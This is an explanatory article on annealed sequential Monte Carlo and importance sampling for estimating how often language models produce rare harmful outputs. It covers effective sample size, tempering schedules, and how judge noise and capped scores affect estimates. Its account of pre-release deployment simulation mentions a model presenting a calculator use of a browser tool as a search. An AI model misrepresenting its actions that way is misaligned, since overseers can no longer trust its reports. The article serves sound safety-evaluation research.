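# Annealed sequential Monte Carlo for finding and measuring rare harmful outputs of AI models

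## Rare failures, particles and importance weights

Annealed sequential Monte Carlo is a family of algorithms for sampling from a probability distribution that is too concentrated or too awkwardly shaped to sample directly. The algorithms start with a distribution that is easy to sample and change it in stages into the hard one. Throughout, they keep a population of candidates, called particles. They give each particle a weight, copy the heavy ones, drop the light ones and perturb the survivors. *An invitation to sequential Monte Carlo samplers* (Dai, Heng and colleagues, 2020) describes how statisticians adopted these methods from signal processing in the early 2000s. Since 2024, AI safety researchers have applied them and their close relatives to language models, which generate text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, to search for harmful outputs that almost never occur and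 to estimate how rare they are.

The target model is the AI model under study. A severity score is a number that measures how close a response comes to the failure of interest, such as the length of a runaway answer or a grader's rating of how dangerous some instructions are. The failure event is the set of prompts or outputs that count as the failure, often all those whose severity score passes a threshold. The reference distribution is the distribution of prompts or outputs that researchers use to define the failure's probability, p. This probability is the share of the reference distribution that lies inside the failure event.

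### A one-in-a-million failure at deployment scale

Developers test a model on far fewer queries than the public will send it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and deployed models' traffic at billions of queries a day. Suppose a model fails on each query independently with probability p, where p is one in a million. The chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a test of 1,000 queries, that chance is 0.1%, so the test will almost certainly find no failures. For a million queries the chance is 63%, and a day with a billion queries would produce roughly a thousand failures.

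The harm from a thousand failures depends on the kind of failure. A rambling answer wastes some computing time. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that run code and manage files with little supervision, where a single unlucky run might delete a company's database. They point out that with a billion users running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

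OpenAI has extended direct measurement with a method called Deployment Simulation. Its researchers take de-identified conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, let the unreleased model write the next reply, and count the replies that a grading model flags. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. The median forecast differed from the rate after release by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a million samples.

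The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that gap to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which more samples would not fix.

### The cost of brute-force sampling

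The obvious way to measure p is to draw N prompts or outputs from the reference distribution, count the failures and divide by N. This brute-force estimate is right on average, and its variance is p(1 − p)/N. Dividing the standard deviation by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

A relative error of δ requires N = 1/(pδ²) samples, as Beck and Zuev (2015) derive in *Rare Event Simulation*. Since Np is the expected number of failures in the sample, a 10% error requires about 100 observed failures and a 1% error about 10,000, whatever the value of p. At p = 10⁻⁶, a 10% error requires 10⁸ samples and a 1% error requires 10¹⁰. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) works through the 1% case. At p = 10⁻⁹, a 10% error requires 10¹¹ samples, which would take a single machine about 3,000 years at one response per second.

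Error has to be relative here because an absolute standard is too easy to meet. When p = 10⁻⁹, an estimate of zero is within a billionth of the truth but useless. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) points out that brute force will most likely return zero unless N is huge. N draws without a failure still make values of p above roughly 3/N implausible, because such values would have produced at least one failure 95% of the time. A million draws without a failure therefore bound p at about three in a million, which still allows 3,000 failures in a billion queries.

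Beck and Zuev stress that the accuracy of brute-force sampling does not depend on the number of dimensions or on the shape of the failure event. The error formula is the same whether the failures lie in one compact region or in a thousand scattered fragments. The methods that need less computation all give up some of this robustness.

### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

Red teaming is the deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a model misbehave. It is good at finding failures, but Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that an automated red-teaming method shifts its sampling towards prompts that cause misbehavior, and so loses the link to any independently chosen distribution of prompts.

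Finding a failing prompt by search gives almost no information about p, the probability that a prompt drawn from the reference distribution fails. It proves that p is at least the reference probability of that prompt, but this bound is usually too small to be useful. If the reference distribution draws 20 tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, any particular prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. The search's success rate doesn't estimate p either. If a tool breaks a model on 30% of its attempts, 0.3 is the failure probability under the tool's own distribution of attempts, which its designers built to be unlike ordinary traffic. The same tool can break two models equally often even if p is 10⁻⁴ for one and 10⁻¹² for the other.

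Estimating the probability of an output can also be easy when finding an input that produces it is infeasible. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit fingerprint. Finding an input that yields a chosen fingerprint is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ for its probability. So a failed search is not evidence that p is zero, nor is a successful one evidence that p is large.

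The meaning of an estimate also depends on the reference distribution. Eshra and colleagues construct theirs artificially, and they warn that the resulting probabilities can be used to compare models in a controlled way but do not measure how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling joins the two goals. It searches where failures are common and then corrects for having done so. Researchers pick a proposal, a distribution q from which to draw candidates, that produces failures much more often than the reference distribution. (From here on, p(x) with an argument is the reference probability of a candidate x, and plain p remains the failure probability.) Each draw x receives the importance weight

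w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

and the estimate of the failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failing draws, divided by N. A failing prompt that the proposal produces a million times more often than the reference distribution therefore counts as a millionth of a failure. The estimate is right on average provided that q gives some probability to every failure that the reference distribution can produce.

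The ideal proposal is the reference distribution restricted to the failure event, also called the event posterior. Every draw from it is a failure whose weight is exactly the failure probability p, so a single draw would give p. Beck and Zuev note that writing down this proposal requires knowing p, so practical methods try to approximate it.

Yang and colleagues split the error of an imperfect proposal into two parts. Let r be the share of the proposal's draws that are failures, and let χ² (the chi-square divergence) measure how unevenly the proposal covers the failure event compared with the event posterior. The squared relative error is then

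(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Brute force is the special case r = p and χ² = 0, which gives back the earlier formula. If a proposal instead fails half the time and has χ² = 1, the bracket equals 3, and a 10% error requires 300 samples, whatever the value of p. This is far fewer than the earlier 10¹¹, which explains the method's appeal. The danger is that a proposal can raise r by concentrating on the failures that are easiest to reach, and χ² then grows without limit.

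### From four weights to a new population

The effective sample size, or ESS, condenses a set of weights into one number:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size equals N, the number of particles, when all weights are equal, and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. In *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019) interpret it as roughly the number of exact draws from the target distribution that would give comparable accuracy. Weight degeneracy is the state in which a few particles have nearly all the weight.

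In this example, four prompts, A to D, all make the target model fail. Each prompt's weight is its probability under the reference distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. Prompt A has probability 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ under the reference distribution and 10⁻⁴ under the proposal, so its weight is 12 × 10⁻⁸.

| Prompt | Weight (× 10⁻⁸) | Share of total weight | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
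|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.75 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0 |

The mean weight, 4 × 10⁻⁸, is the estimate of the failure probability, and A contributes three quarters of it. If the proposal had drawn another prompt like D instead of A, the estimate would have been 1.25 × 10⁻⁸, less than a third as large. The ESS is 16² divided by (144 + 4 + 1 + 1), which is 256/150, or about 1.7. It is well below the maximum of 4 for four particles because A's weight is so much larger than the others.

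Many implementations resample when the ESS falls below N/2, which here is 2. Resampling draws a new population of the same size in which the expected number of copies of each particle is proportional to its weight. The simplest scheme makes N independent draws. Systematic resampling adds less noise. It lays the four shares end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and places four evenly spaced pointers on it, using one random number to set all their positions. If the pointers land at 0.075, 0.325, 0.575 and 0.825, the first three fall in A's stretch (0 to 0.75) and the last in B's (0.75 to 0.875), so the new population is A, A, A, B. If the pointers were slightly further right, the last would fall in C's stretch, and the new population would include C instead of B.

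Each survivor now has the same weight. The algorithm stores the old mean weight before resetting the weights because, in a run of several stages, the product of the stage means is the estimate of the overall probability. A search that discards these means may find the same failures, but it doesn't produce that estimate.

Three of the four particles are now identical, and the move step is meant to separate them. It changes each particle at random, under a rule ensuring that a population that already followed the current target distribution would still follow it afterwards. For the event posterior, one such rule replaces a random token with another chosen uniformly, then queries the target model again. If the new prompt x′ no longer causes the failure, the particle stays as it was. If it does, the algorithm accepts the change with probability p(x′)/p(x), or always when that ratio exceeds 1.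 Every attempted move requires a query, and where failing prompts have no failing neighbours, nearly all the attempts are rejected and the copies remain identical.

Sequential Monte Carlo repeats this cycle of weighting, resampling and moving particles along a path of intermediate distributions. For rare events, Dai and colleagues describe a path defined by rising severity thresholds, called levels. The annealed version instead sharpens the target gradually by increasing an exponent called the inverse temperature.

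### What a high effective sample size can hide

In the example, the ESS gave a useful warning before resampling. Afterwards, the weights are equal and the formula returns 4, its maximum, although the population has only two distinct members. *ABC Samplers* (2018) notes this reset to N and says that one purpose of the move step is to restore variety. An ESS recorded just after resampling is therefore uninformative, and a later recovery in the ESS may reflect only the copying. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) observes that the formula, which uses only the weights, ignores where the samples lie and how similar they are. Harsher variants, such as one divided by the largest share, which gives 1.3 for the four prompts, have the same limitation.

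The error can be worse when the sample misses some failures entirely. Suppose the failure event has two pockets, with reference probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 9.9 × 10⁻⁸, so that p is 10⁻⁷. The proposal covers the small pocket perfectly but lands in the large one only once in a million draws. In a run of 1,000 draws, almost certainly all of them will land in the small pocket. The weights will then be equal, the ESS will be 1,000, its maximum, and the estimate will be 10⁻⁹, a hundred times too low. If one draw lands in the large pocket, its weight is about 0.1 and the estimate jumps to 10⁻⁴, a thousand times too high. The estimate is still right on average over many runs, but a single run will be far off.

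According to *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), a low ESS is a sign that the sampler is malfunctioning, but a high ESS does not establish that it works. Elvira, Martino and Robert argue in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) that the derivation of the ESS formula relies on so many assumptions that the formula is hardly a reasonable approximation of the quantity it stands for. The ESS is still worth computing because a low value can reveal a problem.

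### Prompts, outputs and activations

The particles so far have been prompts, but they can also be outputs or patterns of the target model's internal activations, which are the numbers a network computes between reading its input and choosing a token. Each choice of particle defines a different probability.

A failure rate can be measured over prompts or over outputs. The rate over prompts is the share of the reference distribution that triggers the failure. Eshra and colleagues and ARC both measure it with a deterministic model that always takes the most probable next token, so each prompt either triggers the failure or does not. The rate over outputs is measured for a fixed prompt, with the model choosing its tokens at random. Yang and colleagues estimate this rate, which Jones and colleagues call the prompt's elicitation probability. Averaging it over a distribution of prompts gives the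 overall failure rate under that distribution.

Two models with the same overall failure rate can look very different under other measurements. Suppose the first always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the others, while the second fails on every prompt, but only once in a million attempts. Under ordinary random sampling, both have an overall failure rate of 10⁻⁶. If both are made deterministic, the second model's rate may drop to zero, since the failing continuation is never the most probable one. When outputs are sampled randomly from a single typical prompt, the first model appears perfectly safe while the second still fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶. A filter on prompts could protect the first model but would do nothing for the second.

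Activations offer a way to estimate the probability of failures that no search over inputs can reach, as in the hash example. ARC fits a probability distribution to activations recorded on ordinary inputs, then computes how much of it falls in the region where the model would produce the failure. The result approximates the probability over prompts only as well as the fitted distribution matches the real one far out in its tail, where there are no recorded activations to check it against. Some points in the failure region may correspond to no prompt, so the fitted distribution can assign a positive probability to a failure that no input would cause.

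## Annealed sequential Monte Carlo as a search for maxima

Simulated annealing searches for the highest point of a function by random steps. It turns the function into a probability distribution that is larger at higher points, then sharpens the distribution until almost all the probability lies at the top. The standard method moves a single candidate. Zhou and Chen (2011), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Simulated Annealing*, replaced this candidate with a population of weighted particles and called the result SMC-SA. Liu (2015), in *Posterior Exploration based Sequential Monte Carlo for Global Optimization*, added a proposal that adapts to the points sampled so far. Liu's algorithm, PE-SMC, returns the best point it finds but does not estimate probabilities. To measure rare failures with it, researchers would need to add a reference distribution and keep the weights that an optimiser discards.

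### Annealing a population

Let H(x) be the function to maximise. At temperature T, the Boltzmann distribution gives each point x a density proportional to exp(H(x)/T). This density is nearly flat when T is high, and the highest points dominate it when T is low. Simulated annealing proposes a random step from x to y and accepts it with probability

min(1, exp((H(y) − H(x))/T))

The candidate always takes a proposed step uphill and sometimes takes one downhill, which lets it leave a minor peak. The temperature has to fall slowly because a single candidate needs many steps to adjust to each new distribution.

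SMC-SA speeds up the adjustment by reweighting. It starts with particles spread uniformly over the search space, and each stage k has three steps:

1. Weight every particle by exp(H(x)(1/Tₖ − 1/Tₖ₋₁)), which is the new density divided by the old one, up to a constant.
2. Resample the particles in proportion to their weights.
3. Give each particle one step of simulated annealing at temperature Tₖ.

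Zhou and Chen prove an upper bound on the difference between the population and the Boltzmann distribution, and that SMC-SA is preferable to many independent runs of simulated annealing when the population is large enough. Their analysis assumes that a random step can land anywhere in the search space, with a density above a fixed positive minimum. That minimum is tiny in large spaces, such as the set of all 20-token prompts.

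Liu's objections to SMC-SA are mostly practical. The theory links the cooling rate to the population size but gives no practical way to set either. The annealing step is also local, so a particle rarely reaches a distant peak. Geweke and Frischknecht (2014), in *Exact optimization by means of sequentially adaptive Bayesian learning*, counted five settings in Zhou and Chen's code that a user must choose by hand, and these differed for each of the six test problems.

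### Why the probability moves to the maxima

PE-SMC requires a function f that is positive everywhere, and its target distributions are

π_λ(x) ∝ f(x)^λ

where λ, the inverse temperature, rises from stage to stage. Since f^λ equals exp(λ log f), this is the Boltzmann distribution for the logarithm of f at temperature 1/λ. A point that scores twice as high as another is 32 times as likely at λ = 5 and 1,024 times as likely at λ = 10.

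Liu proves that the target concentrates on the maxima as λ grows. Let f* be the highest score, and choose a small margin ε. Every point that scores below f* − ε has f^λ of at most (f* − ε)^λ. Points that score at least f* − ε/2 have f^λ of at least (f* − ε/2)^λ. The share of probability on the low-scoring points is therefore at most

[(f* − ε)/(f* − ε/2)]^λ × V_low/V_top

where V_low is the volume of the region that scores below f* − ε and V_top is the volume of the region that scores at least f* − ε/2. The fraction in square brackets is less than 1, so its λ-th power shrinks to zero while the ratio of volumes stays fixed. Geweke and Frischknecht prove a similar result for particles that start from a non-uniform distribution, provided that its density has positive lower and finite upper bounds.

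The bound also shows how large λ must be. If the top region is a thousand times smaller, λ has to rise only by a constant amount, because the first factor shrinks exponentially as λ grows. But the result describes the target distribution, which can concentrate on a peak that no particle has visited. Liu concludes that PE-SMC's samples will converge on the maximum, but this follows only if the population keeps matching the target at every stage, which the concentration proof does not establish.

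### A mixture proposal and the four operators that tune it

SMC-SA finds new points only by perturbing old ones. PE-SMC instead draws a new population at each stage from an explicit proposal, which is a weighted mixture of Student-t distributions:

q(x) = Σ αₘ S(x; μₘ, Σₘ, v)

Each component m is a bell-shaped distribution with a centre μₘ, a matrix Σₘ that sets its width and orientation, and a share αₘ of the draws. Several components can cover several peaks at once. The parameter v controls how quickly the density falls with distance from the centre. Liu sets v to 5, which gives heavier tails than a normal distribution. These tails produce more distant draws and reduce the risk of an enormous weight, which occurs at a point where q is almost zero but the target is not.

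At every stage, four operators run in turn.

The first is ordinary importance sampling. It draws N particles from q and gives each one a weight proportional to f(x)^λ/q(x).

The second adjusts the particles one coordinate at a time. It adds normally distributed noise to a coordinate, accepts the change with probability min(1, f(x′)^λ/f(x)^λ), then moves to the next coordinate. In d dimensions, a full sweep takes d evaluations of f per particle.

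The third operator refits the mixture to the weighted particles by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability that each particle came from each component. The second moves each component towards the high-weight particles it probably produced, and updates its width and its share of the mixture. Particles far from a component's centre have less influence on its new centre, so a single outlier cannot move the component far.

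EM can't change the number of components, so the fourth operator adds new ones. The particle with the highest weight is where the target most exceeds the proposal, which may be the edge of a peak that the mixture has missed. PE-SMC centres a new component on that particle, draws more samples from the component and repeats with the new heaviest particle. Liu compares this to a ripple spreading into neglected regions. After every ten additions, the algorithm refits the mixture and deletes components with negligible shares. It stops adding components when ESS/N passes a preset threshold.

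Adding a component can lower the ESS, although Liu argues that it always raises the ESS to some extent. If a draw from the new component lands on a much taller peak, its weight exceeds all the others and the ESS falls, even though the search has made progress. A high ESS can also trigger the stopping rule before any draw has reached the other peaks.

### Choosing the next temperature from the weights

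A large jump in λ leaves a few particles with nearly all the weight, and small jumps waste computation. PE-SMC chooses the size of the jump from the scores it already has. Only the exponent in f(x)^λ/q(x) changes, so it can calculate the current particles' ESS under any larger λ. It picks the λ at which this ESS would be 0.8 times its present value. For example, if 500 particles have an ESS of 400, the next λ lowers it to about 320, and PE-SMC then applies the four operators to raise it again.

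Geweke and Frischknecht had published a similar rule a year earlier, called "targeted tempering", in which each increase in λ reduces the ESS to a fixed fraction of the population, by default one half. Most convergence proofs assume a schedule fixed in advance, but under such rules the schedule depends on the same random particles that it controls. They therefore run the algorithm twice. The first run chooses the temperatures and move sizes, and the second keeps those settings but uses new random numbers.

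Adaptive schedules also make it hard to predict how much computation a run will need. In *Optimised Annealed Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers*, Syed, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues (2024) point out that the number of stages becomes random and that a run stopped early gives no usable estimate. Their alternative produces increasingly precise estimates at known times, which would suit a red team limited to a fixed number of queries.

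In Liu's example run on a 20-dimensional function, λ grew roughly exponentially with the number of stages. Liu considers this consistent with the classical theory of simulated annealing. However, the classical guarantee for a single candidate assumes that λ grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, which is far slower. PE-SMC's fast schedule depends on the proposal having already found the right peaks.

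### Tests in 2 to 20 dimensions

Liu tested PE-SMC on 17 standard functions, some of them in several dimensions. Liu counts 23 cases, but the results table lists 22. The competitors included SMC-SA and particle swarm optimisation, a popular method whose candidates move towards the best points found so far. Each algorithm ran 100 times per case. Particle swarm optimisation used 50 candidates and up to 10,000 iterations. PE-SMC and SMC-SA used 500 particles in 2 dimensions, 2,000 in 5, 5,000 in 10 and 50,000 in 20.

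Particle swarm had the best result in 12 cases and the worst in 3. PE-SMC was best in 10 and never worst, while SMC-SA was best in 2 and worst in 2. These four cases show the range of outcomes, as the average best score over 100 runs:

| Function | Dimensions | True maximum | Particle swarm | SMC-SA | PE-SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggholder | 2 | 2459.6 | 2410.6 | 2436.9 | 2431.4 |
| Easom | 2 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
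| Michalewicz | 10 | 9.660 | 9.456 | 9.316 | 9.660 |
| Rastrigin | 20 | 200 | 199.78 | 196.37 | 199.92 |

PE-SMC won four of the five cases with more than two dimensions, and Liu concludes that it is preferable in higher dimensions. But only one of those cases had 20 dimensions, and the evaluation budgets were unequal. The swarm could evaluate the function at most 500,000 times per run, while a single sweep of PE-SMC's second operator needs a million evaluations with 50,000 particles and 20 coordinates.

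The Easom function most resembles a rare failure, since it has one narrow peak on a large flat plain. SMC-SA's average of 0.50 suggests that it missed the peak in about half of its runs. Part of PE-SMC's advantage may come from its target. The score falls off roughly as exp(−r²) with the distance r from the peak, so it is about 10⁻¹¹ at five units and 10⁻¹⁶ at six. SMC-SA's weights depend on the difference between these scores, which is negligible, while PE-SMC's depend on their ratio, which is about 60,000, so PE-SMC still strongly favors the closer point.

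Liu lists several limitations. PE-SMC "still suffers from curse of dimensionality", partly because the weights become more uneven as dimensions are added, and extending it to very high dimensions with an acceptable amount of computation remains an open problem. The ESS can be misleading when all the particles sit around a local peak far from the true maximum. The user also has to guess the first λ, and Liu suggests a value well above 1 for functions with broad plateaus and well below 1 for functions with sharp peaks.

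### From an objective function to a severity score

The following translation to red teaming is a construction, not an experiment. Liu tested PE-SMC only on mathematical functions. Let x be a prompt, let f(x) be a judge's severity score for the target model's response, on a scale from just above 0 to 1, and let p(x) be the reference distribution. The targets become

π_λ(x) ∝ p(x) f(x)^λ

At λ = 0 the target is the reference distribution, so the first particles are ordinary prompts. As λ rises, the target puts more weight on prompts with severe responses, but prompts with equally severe responses are still weighted by how common they are under p. The concentration proof still applies, with reference probabilities in place of volumes.

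When λ rises from λₖ₋₁ to λₖ, the reference probability cancels and each particle's incremental weight is

f(x)^(λₖ − λₖ₋₁)

The product of the mean incremental weights over all stages, with resampling after each, estimates Z(λ), the average of f^λ under the reference distribution. As Syed and colleagues explain, this estimate is right on average for a suitable run of annealed sequential Monte Carlo. Z(λ) is not yet a failure probability, because harmless prompts also contribute to it. One more correction removes them and undoes the tilt towards severe responses:

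P(failure) = Z(λ) × average of [f(x)^(−λ) if x fails, otherwise 0]

where the average is over the particles of the final stage. Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, use the same identity for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps. They prove that their estimate is right on average however badly the score steers the particles, although a bad score increases its variance. With a climate model and events of probability 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, their method was 9 to 1,413 times faster than brute force.

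PE-SMC redraws its population from a mixture, so after the search, researchers could freeze that mixture and use it as the proposal for plain importance sampling. This works well only if the mixture covers all the important failures.

### Too much annealing loses most of the failures

The largest possible λ is best for optimisation but not for measuring failure probability, because the limit λ → ∞ leaves only the prompts with the highest score. Suppose that failure means a score of at least 0.8, and that of 1,001 equally common failing prompts, 1,000 score exactly 0.8 and one scores 1. At λ = 50, the worst prompt has about 70,000 times the weight of each of the others and 98.6% of the probability within the failure event. At λ = 100, the other 1,000 together have only about two ten-millionths of that probability.

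A population of 500 particles would then almost certainly consist of copies of the worst prompt. The formula would count one failing prompt instead of 1,001, so the estimated probability would be about a thousand times too low. As in the earlier example with two pockets of failures, the ESS would be at its maximum, and only very rare runs with huge overestimates would keep the estimate right on average.

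Capping the score solves this problem. *Adaptive reduced tempering For Bayesian inverse problems and rare event simulation* (Cérou, Héas and Rousset, 2024) defines the score so that every point beyond the failure threshold gets the same maximum value. For a judge with a threshold of 0.8, the capped score is min(f(x), 0.8)/0.8, which equals 1 for every failure and is less than 1 for everything else. Raising λ then removes harmless prompts without favoring some failures over others. As λ rises, the target approaches the event posterior and Z(λ) falls towards the failure probability.

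### Moving through text on a limited budget

PE-SMC's mixture does not suit text. If each token corresponds to a vector of 4,096 numbers, a 20-token prompt is a point in 81,920 dimensions. The matrix for a single Student-t component would then have about 3.4 billion distinct entries, too many to estimate from a few thousand particles. Most draws would also fall between token vectors and correspond to no prompt.

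In *State Space Emulation and Annealed Sequential Monte Carlo for High Dimensional Optimization*, Cai and Chen (2019) build each candidate one coordinate at a time, using samples from a higher temperature to guide the construction at a lower one. They apply the method to statistical and financial problems, such as curve fitting and planning a series of trades. Prompts could be built the same way, since a prompt is also a sequence and a language model can supply a distribution for each next token.

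If the reference distribution is a language model that writes prompts of a fixed length, the model can also provide the move step by rewriting everything after a random position in the prompt. The reference probabilities cancel in the acceptance ratio, so the algorithm accepts the new prompt y in place of the current prompt x with probability min(1, (f(y)/f(x))^λ). At λ = 10, it accepts 31% of moves from a score of 0.9 to 0.8 and about one in 59,000 moves from 0.9 to 0.3. According to Geweke and Frischknecht, if the algorithm accepts no moves, cooling eventually turns the whole population into copies of the best initial draw.

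Changing λ needs no new queries, since the algorithm can reuse the stored scores. Most of the queries come from the moves. With 500 particles, 20 stages and five attempted moves per stage, a run takes 50,500 queries to the target model and as many calls to the judge. Cérou and colleagues reduce the computation by using an approximation to the score that is faster to evaluate, which they improve during the run by computing the true score at selected points. They raise λ only as far as the approximation's accuracy allows. In their experiments, which included a problem from physics, this cut the computation by nearly a factor of 10 at similar accuracy. A small judge model could serve as the approximation in red teaming, but if it gave low scores to one kind of failure, the search would tend to avoid the prompts that produce it.

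### Ten failing prompts in a million

Consider a reference distribution that is uniform over 1,000,000 prompts. Ten of them fail, with a score of 0.9, and the rest score 0.3. The true failure probability is 10⁻⁵. A failing prompt scores three times as high as a harmless one, so its relative weight is 3^λ, and the share of the target held by the ten failures is

10 × 3^λ / (10 × 3^λ + 999,990)

| λ | Weight of a failing prompt relative to a harmless one | Share held by the ten failures |
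|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001% |
| 5 | 243 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 37% |
| 15 | 14,348,907 | 99% |

In theory, annealing works quickly. At λ = 10, Z(λ) is 9.39 × 10⁻⁶, the failures hold 37.1% of the mass, and f^(−λ) is 2.87 for each failure. Multiplying these three numbers gives 10⁻⁵, the correct probability of failure.

A real run starts with a sample, however, and 500 random prompts have only a 0.5% chance of including at least one of the ten failures. In the other 99.5% of runs, every particle scores 0.3, so the weights are equal at every λ, the ESS stays at 500 and resampling favours no particle. No increase in λ can bring the ESS down to 0.8 of its value, so the rule for choosing the next temperature has no solution. The estimated probability is zero unless a later move finds a failure.

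Runs that happen to draw a failing prompt also give wrong estimates. With one failing prompt among 500, the ESS rule sets λ to about 2.3, and resampling makes about 12 copies of that prompt. If moves rarely cross between harmless and failing prompts, the estimate stays near 1 in 500, which is 200 times too high.

Han, Iyer and Slepčev (2025), in *Polynomial Complexity Sampling from Multimodal Distributions Using Sequential Monte Carlo*, explain when annealing avoids this problem. They study energy functions, whose low-energy valleys correspond to high-scoring peaks. If every valley keeps a non-negligible share of the probability as the temperature falls, the particles don't need to cross between valleys at low temperatures. The initial population has roughly the right number in each, and resampling adjusts the proportions. The computation required then grows approximately as the fourth power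 of the inverse temperature instead of exponentially. They note that their theorem does not apply when a valley's share becomes exponentially small, because sampling would then require simulating rare events. The ten failing prompts start with one part in 100,000 of the probability, too little for 500 particles to represent.

### Why a yes-or-no score defeats tempering

The problem in the example is that there are only two scores. For every λ, the target is a mixture of the reference distribution restricted to harmless prompts and the reference distribution restricted to failures. Raising λ changes the proportions of the mixture but not the relative probabilities of the harmless prompts, so it does not guide particles at harmless prompts towards failures.

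When every score is exactly 0 or 1, the target jumps straight from the reference distribution to the event posterior, because 0^λ = 0 and 1^λ = 1 for every positive λ. If no initial particle scores 1, all the weights are zero and resampling is impossible.

Intermediate scores change this. Suppose that 50,000 of the harmless prompts score 0.5 and another 1,000 score 0.7. About 25 of the 500 initial particles then score 0.5. By λ = 5.8, resampling alone would raise their share to about half of the population. If one edit in fifty turns a 0.5 prompt into a 0.7 prompt, a single round of moves finds about five 0.7 prompts, and the process can repeat from those. A few thousand queries could reach a failure that brute force would need about 100,000 to find. There is no such gain if the prompts that score 0.7 are no easier to edit into failures than any others.

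Engineers who study rare events usually replace the yes-or-no verdict with a smooth curve. *Multilevel Sequential Importance Sampling for Rare Event Estimation* (2019) uses Φ(−G/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and G is a safety margin that is zero or negative when the system fails. Shrinking σ in stages turns the curve from a gentle slope into a step. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) does the same with another S-shaped curve, because the plain verdict gives little or no gradient information while failures are rare. Subedi and colleagues smooth the event for the same reason. All three methods need a graded quantity underlying the verdict, and so do the rising severity thresholds that Eshra and colleagues use in place of temperatures.

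For a language model, the graded quantity might be a rating from 1 to 10, the probability that a judge model assigns to the verdict "harmful", or the number of steps from a forbidden procedure in the response. Researchers could also sample many responses to each prompt and use the share that fails. But if a prompt fails once in a million attempts, they would need about a million responses to distinguish it from a prompt that never fails.

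With graded scores, λ amplifies the judge's errors as well as differences in severity. Suppose each score equals the true severity multiplied by a random error of about 10% (a log-normal factor with σ = 0.1). Even if all responses are equally severe, the ESS falls to a fraction exp(−λ²σ²) of the population, which is 78% at λ = 5, 37% at λ = 10 and 11% at λ = 15. The surviving particles are those that the judge overrated, by about 10% on average at λ = 10. Averaging four independent judgments halves the error but takes four times as much judge compute. Rescoring the final particles with a fresh judgment reveals the overrating, but it does not recover prompts that the algorithm dropped because the judge underrated them.

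Annealing concentrates samples on the judge's false alarms as well as on real failures. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 and the true failure probability is 10⁻⁵, there are about ten false alarms for every real failure.

Noise can also hide a failed search. In most runs of the ten-prompt example, the scores tie at exactly 0.3, so the ESS is suspiciously constant at 500 for every λ. With 10% noise in the scores, the ESS rule would choose a first λ of about 4.7 and continue in steps of similar size. The schedule would look normal even though the algorithm was selecting prompts based only on the judge's errors.

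## Why weights degenerate as dimension grows, and what annealing repairs

Importance weights become uneven when the proposal and the target differ slightly in many dimensions at once. A 20-token prompt has 20 such dimensions, and a pattern of activations may have thousands. A proposal can match the target well in each dimension but poorly overall, because the weight multiplies the small mismatches together. Annealing divides one large correction into several small ones. Under favourable conditions, the computation required then grows as a power of the dimension instead of exponentially.

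As a simple example of both effects, suppose each particle is a list of d independent numbers. The proposal distribution for each number is N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is N(0.5,1). These two bell curves share about 80% of their area. In the earlier notation for annealing, the reference distribution p is N(0,1) in each coordinate, the score is f(x) = exp(½Σxⱼ), and raising λ from 0 to 1 moves every mean from 0 to 0.5.

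### One jump in a hundred dimensions

The weight of a draw is a product with one factor for each coordinate:

w(x) = exp(x₁/2 − 1/8) × … × exp(x_d/2 − 1/8)

Under the proposal, each factor averages 1 and its square averages e^(1/4), or about 1.28. The coordinates are independent, so the second moment of the weight (the average of w²) is the product of the d squared factors' averages, e^(d/4). In a very large population, the ESS as a share of N is therefore e^(−d/4).

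| Dimensions | Second moment of the weight | ESS as a share of N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 78% |
| 10 | 12.2 | 8% |
| 100 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 200 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |

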